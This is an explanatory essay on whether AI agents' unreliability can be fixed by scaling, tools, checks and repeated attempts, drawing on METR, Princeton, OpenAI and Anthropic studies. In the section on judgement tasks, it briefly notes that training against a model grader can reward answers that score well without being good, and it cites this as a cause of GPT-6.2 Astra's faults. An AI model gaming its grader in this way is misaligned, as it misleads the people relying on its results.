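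METR's figures for how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. It had no valid measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in late November by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error that large, a 12-hour horizon might really be as short as 5 hours or as long as 28.

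An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, so the trend is more certain than any single figure. But the check couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend by making the times for long tasks too short compared with the others. METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 gives some reassurance about the individual figures. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with the larger set of tasks, most stayed within their earlier margins of error.

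### Why both results can be right

The METR trend implies that models become more dependable on any fixed task. With GPT-5's value of $\beta$, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.57 to the log-odds of success on every task in the set. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the success rate on a task that a model now completes half the time would rise as shown in the table below. The last column applies the Princeton formula and assumes that runs are independent and have the same chance of success.

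| Date of the newest model | Chance of success | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 2% | 0.91 |
| One year ago | 13% | 0.54 |
| Now | 50% | 0 |
| In one year | 87% | 0.54 |
| In two years | 98% | 0.91 |

The chance of success rises throughout, but consistency falls for two years before it recovers. A model improving on a task it once always failed has to pass through a stage where it sometimes succeeds, which makes its results less consistent. In a benchmark with many tasks, some would be leaving that stage while others were entering it, so average consistency could stay flat for years while models improved on every task.

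A model's consistency score also depends on the mix of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if the chance of success depended only on task length and the runs were independent. The Princeton formula gives a set of identical outcomes a consistency of 1, so METR's data would average at least 0.83. METR's tasks range from less than a minute to about 30 hours, and most are either easy or hopeless for a given model. A benchmark made up mainly of tasks at the edge of a model's ability would give the same model a much lower score.

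This explanation doesn't remove all of the Princeton group's concerns. On GAIA, some of the newest models got worse at distinguishing their good answers from their bad ones, which getting better at the task doesn't obviously explain. A higher success rate without better warning of failure only partly helps a user who has to decide which results to check. METR's horizons don't measure such warnings.

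### OpenAI's record of delegated research

OpenAI has published figures on real work, which neither METR nor the Princeton group tested. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents were speeding up the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

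Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the coding work as core software engineering.

OpenAI warns that researchers changed what they delegated over this period, so the rates don't come from a fixed test. A different mix of work can raise the average even if agents don't improve. If tasks were split evenly between monitoring and serving code, the success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, it would be 65.5%. A changing mix could also lower the average, because people may hand over harder jobs as they come to trust their agents. An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that agents were taking on more complex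 tasks and succeeding more often.

The four percentages also allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. This requires assuming that the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a doubling scale, and fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the percentages.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
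| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these estimates, the length of task that agents completed 50% of the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the length they completed 80% of the time grew only 1.3-fold. This would mean that capability improved much faster than reliability. But the 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimated task length at 80% success would have been 24 minutes.

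Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that METR's chart would predict 80% horizons for the same models 33 times as long as the actual horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. His ratios imply actual 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest.

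For the predicted horizons in this comparison, Naam used extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than METR's measurements. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work because they have clear instructions and a program can score them. The people it timed were skilled but new to each project, so they probably took longer than an insider would. A job that OpenAI's staff would count as one hour might therefore count as several on METR's scale. Naam also discusses the objection that some delegated research tasks may have been impossible.

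These differences affect the length of the horizons more than the speed of improvement. For tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI, the log-odds of success rose by 0.15 a month. METR's doubling time, combined with GPT-5's $\beta$, gives 0.16. The close match is partly luck, since METR's interval runs from 0.12 to 0.27 and GPT-5 is an older model. But it suggests that agents have been improving on real research tasks of a few hours at about the speed METR's trend implies, from a much lower starting point. The faster growth may not extend to short tasks, where agents already succeed often and would need to succeed almost every time.

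### How long until 99%?

It is tempting to extend OpenAI's figures into the future. A straight line would take the success rate past 100% within a year and a half. Log-odds avoid this impossible result, because a constant gain in log-odds moves the success rate quickly near 50% and ever more slowly near 100%. The log-odds were −1.208 at 23% and −0.160 at 46%, and seven months separate March from October, so the monthly gain was

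$$\frac{-0.160-(-1.208)}{7}\approx 0.150.$$

A 90% success rate has log-odds of 2.197, so at this pace agents would reach it in $(2.197+0.160)/0.150 \approx 16$ months, in about February 2028. They would reach 99% in about 32 months. The same calculation for the longer tasks, which gained 0.183 a month, gives slightly earlier dates.

| Success rate | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|
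| 90% | 16 months | 15 months |
| 99% | 32 months | 28 months |
| 99.9% | 47 months | 41 months |

In this projection, agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones after about 14 months. That is hard to believe, because longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. At least one of the two rates of improvement must change, but the figures don't show which.

The table is therefore arithmetic, not a forecast. It uses only two dates, and the tasks changed between them. Progress could speed up, as it did just after Cotra published her prediction, or stop short of the higher rates. If agents always failed on 5% of these tasks for a reason that further training couldn't remove, their success rate could still have doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October, but it would never pass 95%.

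## Are there failures that scaling cannot remove?

Failures that a model repeats every time would set a lasting ceiling only if something prevented further training from removing them. Researchers have suggested several possible obstacles. Language models may be bound to state some falsehoods, they don't learn from their users' corrections as an employee would, their training depends on a clear signal of success, and they may become less consistent as they grow or as their tasks get longer.

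### Are false statements unavoidable?

When a language model states something false as if it were true, researchers call it a hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, from 2024, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that no model can avoid hallucinations entirely. They treated a model as a program $h$ that turns a question into an answer, and the truth as a function $f$ that gives the right answer to every question. Their proof puts the models in one list, $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, and all possible questions in another, $s_1, s_2, \ldots$. It then builds a truth that disagrees with the first model on question 1, with the first two models on question 2, and so on:

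$$f(s_i) \notin \{h_1(s_i), h_2(s_i), \ldots, h_i(s_i)\}.$$

The seventh model then gets the seventh question and every later question wrong. Every model in the list likewise gets infinitely many questions wrong.

Scaling cannot remove the failure this proof establishes, but the proof has little bearing on a task like processing a folder of receipts. Xu and colleagues chose the ground truth to contradict the models, and the same argument applies to the software that runs a bank. They counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. They also fixed the models before choosing the truth, so the models could not look anything up, whereas an agent can open the folder and read the receipt.

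*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues, comes closer to real models. It starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compared writing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true. They imagined a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A pretrained model can act as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If this judge is wrong at a rate $e_{\text{judge}}$, the share of false statements in the model's own writing is at least

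$$e_{\text{writing}} \ge 2\,e_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and $\delta$ is close to zero if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If falsehoods far outnumber truths and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be false.

Facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people, are especially hard to judge, and even a larger model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

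But this result applies only to models that have to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a database of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucinations persist after pretraining largely because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

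They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance $p$ of being right should then answer only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > t.$$

With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model's confidence is 60%, it would lose three points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

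The usual score, the share of questions answered correctly, can hide large differences in error rates. In a comparison OpenAI published, its model o4-mini got 24% of a set of short factual questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher despite making almost three times as many errors.

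Even so, GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it did answer. Declining also leaves the job unfinished, so an agent with a search tool should look up the missing fact, but it must first detect that the fact is missing. Rabanser and colleagues found that models' confidence has become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones on GAIA. For practical work, that finding is therefore more worrying than the impossibility proof.

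### Can a model learn on the job?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, from June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that language models would soon replace office workers, because they do not improve with experience. He had spent about 100 hours using them to build small tools for his podcast, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and rated the models at about five out of ten. A human editor might start at the same level but would improve over several months by learning what the audience liked and thinking about past mistakes, while a model would start from the same place every day.

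Patel compared this with teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong, and the next beginner has to learn to play from the teacher's notes.

The comparison fits how companies usually run the models, because a user's correction doesn't change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Patel accepts that models can learn within a session. When he wrote essays with one, its suggestions improved after he rewrote several of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

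One reply is to keep the session going. A context of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words, which would take someone just over six days to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. That is enough for a manual and a lot of correspondence, but much less than an employee takes in over a year. Models also make poorer use of a long context. But their scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that involves working out unfamiliar environments, rose steeply in 2026, which suggests that they have become better at learning within a session.

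Another reply is that the model can keep notes, which the harness puts into the next session's context. This works well for a rule that fits in a sentence, such as using the exchange rate from the date of purchase, but less well for Patel's sense of what makes a good clip.

A model can also damage its notes by rewriting them. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, from October 2025, Qizheng Zhang and colleagues describe an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and whose accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it scored without notes. To prevent this, the researchers' method adds and edits separate entries instead of rewriting all the notes. On agent tasks, it beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6%.

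Researchers are also trying to put new lessons into the weights. The obvious method, training the model a little more on each correction, can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, also from October 2025. After they taught a model new facts by ordinary training, its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the small part of a special memory that was most relevant to the new facts, the model learned just as much and the score fell by 11%.

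*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, published by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues in January 2026, takes another approach. One copy of a model is given a worked example in its context and acts as teacher to a second copy that hasn't seen it. The second copy attempts the task, and training moves its answers towards what the teacher would have written. In Shenfeld's experiments, a single model learned several skills in succession without losing the earlier ones. The method depends on the teacher's ability to learn from an example, so stronger models should make better teachers. Chen and colleagues later used a similar method to help models handle requests that arrive in pieces.

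The same month, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training a model on the problem it was trying to solve. The model found faster programs for graphics chips and improved a known bound on a problem of Paul Erdős. Each problem had a numerical score for comparing attempts, which Patel's podcast clips lack.

A company that wanted its models to learn from millions of users would also have to store separate changes for each customer, keep one customer's secrets out of another's answers, and decide which corrections to trust, because users are sometimes wrong. Patel himself doesn't regard the problem as permanent. In December 2025 he expected AI companies to release a partial form of continual learning in 2026, and thought reaching a human level might take another five to ten years.

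### Why coding and mathematics came first

Reinforcement learning depends on knowing which attempts succeeded. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task and each attempt $i$ receives a score $r_i$. Training makes an attempt more or less likely according to how far its score is from the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

If two of eight programs pass their tests, those two get +0.75 each and the other six get −0.25 each. If all eight fail, they all match the average, so each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

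This makes reinforcement learning well suited to reducing random failures, but weaker against fixed ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way beat the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but fell behind them when each had many. The training had mainly made models more dependable at problems they could already solve sometimes. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained a model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. More training can therefore remove some fixed failures, at least where a program can recognise a correct answer.

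The speed of the checker matters too. If testing a program takes ten seconds, a thousand computers can check 100,000 attempts in about 17 minutes. If an expert needs half an hour to assess each attempt, 100,000 attempts would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Judging a research direction can take months, because someone has to pursue it first.

Progress in AI sped up at about the time companies turned to this kind of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A related Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning would produce this pattern, though the timing doesn't prove that it was the cause.

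METR's November 2026 update included tasks that rely more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models show signs of improvement. METR described the best designs from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". That bar must be lower than a test METR would want to use. It would help to know how many human researchers' designs would pass these two standards, since most first ideas for a test are probably not very good. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

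Earlier evaluations support the same conclusion. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered most. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

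Judgement may be trainable even if models' judgement is weak in 2026. In September METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. Once people have rated a set of arguments, a program can compare a model's ratings with theirs in seconds. Many practical decisions can be checked the same way. An accountancy firm has years of records showing which dinners its staff accepted as business expenses, so a company could train a model to predict those decisions.

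The model may learn the staff's mistakes from such records along with their good sense, and a new tax rule can make old decisions misleading. If a company uses another model as the grader instead, training may reward answers that score well without being good. Mowshowitz explains some of GPT-6.2 Astra's faults this way. For a new research direction, there may be no old decisions to copy. The lack of a success signal is therefore a much greater obstacle for some judgement tasks than for others.

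### Do larger models fail less consistently?

The Princeton group found that larger models were usually better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run. Princeton's online summary of the study suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. A weakness that grew with model size would be a problem for anyone who expects scaling to end the unreliability.

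That would explain why they take different steps, but not why they get different results. A person who knows three routes to the station may take a different one each day and always catch the train. The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which often does no harm. Some of a small model's consistency may also come from failing every time.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January 2026 by Alexander Hägele and colleagues in a research programme run by Anthropic, looked more closely at the errors themselves. The researchers split a model's error into two parts:

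$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

In all the frontier models the researchers tested, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as incoherent as smaller models or more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimisation program, and bias fell faster with size than variance did. They concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

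The LessWrong writer RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that larger models were more coherent in nearly all of the paper's experiments and that its summary gave too much weight to the exceptions. He also objected to treating all bias alike, because a model that lacks an ability will make systematic errors without pursuing a consistent goal.

The ratio can also be misleading. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 25% to 60%, even though the larger model has a quarter of the small model's total error and a lower variance.

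On a single pass-or-fail task, the measure has to rise as a model improves. If the chance of success is $p$, the error splits into

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term is the variance, and dividing it by $1-p$ leaves $p$. A model that passes 90% of its attempts therefore has an incoherence of 90%, compared with 10% for a model that passes 10%. A good model's few failures necessarily look random, because the model usually succeeds at the same task.

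Across many tasks, incoherence can be much lower than the success rate, because the model fails some tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra's incoherence can be estimated from its three attempts at each ShellBench case. With three attempts, the usual estimate of variance is 1/3 when the results are mixed and zero when they are all the same. Astra had mixed results in 26.3% of cases and failed 37.5% of attempts. Its incoherence was therefore about $(0.263/3)/0.375$, or 23%, so most of its error on these cases was systematic.

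The finding about length is harder to explain by arithmetic. Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same question and found more incoherence when a model happened to reason for longer than usual. But a model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong, so the length could be a symptom of the incoherence rather than its cause. Either way, users have reason to check the result when an agent takes far longer than usual on a familiar task.

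The Princeton researchers think consistency has improved slowly because AI companies haven't made it a goal. Calibration and safety, by contrast, have clearly improved, which the researchers take as evidence that deliberate training works. They are guessing about what companies do in private, but a company could test the guess by scoring a model on its worst result in a group of attempts as well as on its average, and seeing whether the gap between good and bad runs narrows.

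### More computing power or better training?

Whether scaling can remove a failure depends partly on the kind of scaling. A company can train a larger model with more computing power, or it can improve the data, the training methods and the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Recent figures from Anthropic and OpenAI help to separate these approaches, which public debate often treats as one.

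Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and that outside estimates of the computing power used for its models have usually been too high.

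Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss $L$ of $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. Researchers sometimes report this as a perplexity, $e^L$, which here is 8.

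Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The tests used different settings, so small differences may mean little. Still, the gains must have come largely from what happened after pretraining.

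The start-up founder looking for security holes got little from the last two of those versions, which suggests that post-training can raise a model's score on a general index of ability without helping much with a particular job.

OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

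The recent improvement in pretraining is a partial test of what better prediction can do alone. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports that progress on measures of capability hasn't sped up as much, and researchers don't agree on why. A further drop in loss may therefore not bring an equal gain in practical reliability.

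Better data also accounts for much of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed amount of computing power, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so the relative contributions of data and design may be different in frontier models.

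The effects of computing power and methods are hard to separate completely. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one 4 times as efficient. One could reasonably credit half of such a gain to the method and half to the larger run.

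Companies also need computing power to find better methods. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress as proportional to $\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$. Doubling the research labour, whether human or AI, would make progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling the computing power for experiments as well would make it twice as fast. Kaplan agrees that computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

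The source of the gains matters for reliability because a larger training run will tend to overlook the same problems as a smaller one. If every test rewards guessing, a bigger model may just guess more convincingly. But a failure that has survived several generations of larger models may disappear once someone trains a model to avoid it.

### Which of these limits could last?

Only the limit proved by Xu and colleagues must hold for every future language model, and it holds for every other computer program too. Kalai and colleagues also proved their inequality, but a model can avoid much of the error it implies by declining to answer or looking things up. Learning on the job and training without a clear signal of success are difficult with present methods. Guessing and inconsistency look more like problems that training has neglected.

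| Failure | Kind of limit | Evidence that would count against this sorting |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to some possible question | Proved | None, since the proof covers every program |
| Confident guesses about rare facts | Proved for pretrained models that must answer, otherwise a neglected target | Models keep guessing after training that penalises wrong answers |
| Losing a user's corrections | Present methods | New lessons keep damaging old skills in large models, whatever the method |
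| Poor judgement where nothing can check the result | Present methods | Judgement stays flat for years while verifiable tasks improve |
| Different results from the same request | Probably a neglected target | Direct training for consistency fails |

The proved limits don't cover the duplicated dinner from the receipts job, because both receipts are in the folder. If the agent misses the duplicate again after the user has pointed it out, it has failed to retain the correction. But a company could easily create thousands of folders with known duplicates and train a model to find them, so even a failure on every run today would be weak evidence that language models can never do it.

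## How much do tools, checks and repeated attempts add?

A company can catch the duplicated dinner receipt without training a new model, by adding a short program that lists any two receipts with the same date, place and amount. The agent then stops missing the second receipt, even though the model itself is no better. The software around the model can also run it several times and compare the answers, or run it again when a test fails. The gain depends on whether the model repeats its errors and on how good the check is.

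### Voting

Suppose a model reads the amount on a receipt correctly 90% of the time. If the harness asks three times and takes the answer that at least two runs agree on, the chance that this majority is right is

$$0.9^3 + 3\times 0.9^2\times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and five votes would cut it to 0.9%.

The calculation assumes that an error in one run doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Suppose instead that half of the errors come from receipts the model always misreads in the same way, for example because a faded 3 looks like an 8. Voting over three runs then gives 94.2% accuracy, and adding more runs cannot raise it above 95%. If all of the errors are like this, voting over three runs triples the cost and leaves accuracy at 90%.

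Voting can even make results worse. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare, such as readings of an amount. Three versions of a report will all differ, so someone has to judge which is best.

### Trying again

To retry, a harness needs a checker that can recognise a good result. If a model succeeds on 60% of its attempts and a perfect checker rejects every failure, the chance of a success within three tries is

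$$1-0.4^3 = 0.936.$$

The harness stops at the first success, so it makes only 1.56 attempts on average. With a good checker, a cheap model can therefore be better value than a slightly stronger one. Koc and colleagues estimate that each ShellBench attempt cost $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra, so five attempts with Sol would cost less than one with Astra. The two models' pass rates were only about a point apart.

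Most checkers make mistakes, though. Suppose one accepts every right answer but also accepts one wrong answer in five. On each attempt, it accepts a right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 8% of the time ($0.4 \times 0.2$). The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{0.08}{0.60+0.08} \approx 12\%.$$

Further retries make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't lower this share. In the results after up to three tries, the same checker does much worse when the task is harder for the model.

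| Model's chance of success per try | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 85.3% | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 32.8% | 26.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The last row shows a task the model gets wrong on every try. Retrying only gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the check. A wrong answer gets accepted 20% of the time with one try and almost half the time with three.

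Language models that grade other models' work can pass work that people would fail. When Koc and colleagues had people re-grade a sample of individual ShellBench criteria, the model grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, had passed 12 of the 76 that people failed, or nearly one in six. It had also failed 16 of the 202 that people passed. The sample was not random, so the rates across all decisions may differ, and nobody re-graded whole tasks.

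Cases that the agent fails on every attempt also limit how much a perfect checker can help. In the simple model that fits GPT-6 Astra's results, these make up 22% of cases, so unlimited retries would raise the pass rate to 78% at most. A retry is more likely to succeed if something changes first. For example, the harness can pass on the error message from a failed test, start with an empty context, or switch to another model.

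Some useful checks are much simpler than the task. A program may not be able to judge whether a restaurant suits four friends, but it can easily check whether the answer names any files. Agents in ShellBench had often found the information they left out. Unnamed sources alone lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by about eight points, so a check that made the agent add every missing source could raise its score by about as much.

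### A million moves without a mistake

Voting can let even a small model complete a very long task if the task splits into small enough steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. The reasoning models in Apple's study had failed on the same puzzle at around eight disks.

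In each call, the model received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned only the next move and the new positions. It never saw the rest of the record, so neither a growing context nor its own earlier errors could make it less accurate. In the researchers' trials, the error rate per move stayed about the same when they added disks, whereas the models in Apple's study got worse as the puzzle grew.

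The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and doesn't reason at length before it answers. For each move, the harness kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and has only one wrong alternative, a lead of $k$ votes selects the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and the chance of getting all $s$ moves right is this number to the power $s$. Without voting, a model that made one error per thousand moves would have almost no chance of finishing. The probability has more than 450 zeros after the decimal point. The formula gives the lead it would need for at least a 95% chance.

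| Error rate per move | Lead needed | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 votes | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 votes | 4.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 votes | 10 |

The system completed the puzzle without an error. It made at least three calls per move, so more than three million calls in total. The researchers estimate that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. The number of votes needed for each move rises slowly with the length of the job, so doubling the number of moves a little more than doubles the cost.

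The votes also had to be reasonably independent. The researchers noticed that answers tended to get longer when the model's reasoning went wrong, and that answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. They therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

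Most work may not divide so neatly. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next move depends only on the positions of the disks, and the researchers supplied both the strategy and the steps. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many important tasks are hard to split this way. Larger pieces quickly become expensive. At one error per thousand moves, only about one run in 22,000 would get through 10,000 moves without a mistake, so the harness would hardly ever have two matching runs to count as votes. By their formula, giving each call 10,000 moves would cost about 15,000 times as much as giving it one.

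Splitting a job can also hide an error. One call per receipt would work well for reading amounts and dates, but a model that sees only one receipt at a time can't notice that two are for the same dinner, and voting wouldn't help. The harness could make a separate call for every pair, or 4,950 calls for 100 receipts, but someone would first have to think to check for duplicates. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test agents that vote on how to split a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

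### The same model in two harnesses

A harness can make a large difference just by letting a model keep what it has worked out. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar environments whose rules they must discover by acting. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models.

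ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The adapted run cost less too, at $19,000 against $26,000, perhaps because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

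OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score to declare the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the model scores 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness. The harness clearly matters, but it can't explain the whole score, because preserving a model's reasoning doesn't give it the rules of a game. Scores in the standard harness rose from under 1% to 70.3% in about eight months, so the models must have improved a great deal. GPT-6 Astra lost 37 points in the standard harness and almost none in the other, so failures in one harness don't necessarily show a limit of the model.

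The harness mattered less in ShellBench. In the December version of the study, 18 models ran in all five harnesses, and their average score ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7% depending on the harness. These are full agent harnesses, and most attempts take only a few minutes, so preserving reasoning over a long session probably matters less.

Some models work poorly with particular harnesses, which the averages don't show. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in a harness called Pi but only 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, where Claude Fable 5.2 passed 63.0%. For the five highest-scoring models, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 9.6 points. Within a single harness, the median gap between the best and worst of those five models was 7.9 points. Someone already using one of the best models might therefore gain as much from changing the harness as from changing the model.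 Koc and colleagues warn against generalizing from five models they picked by score.

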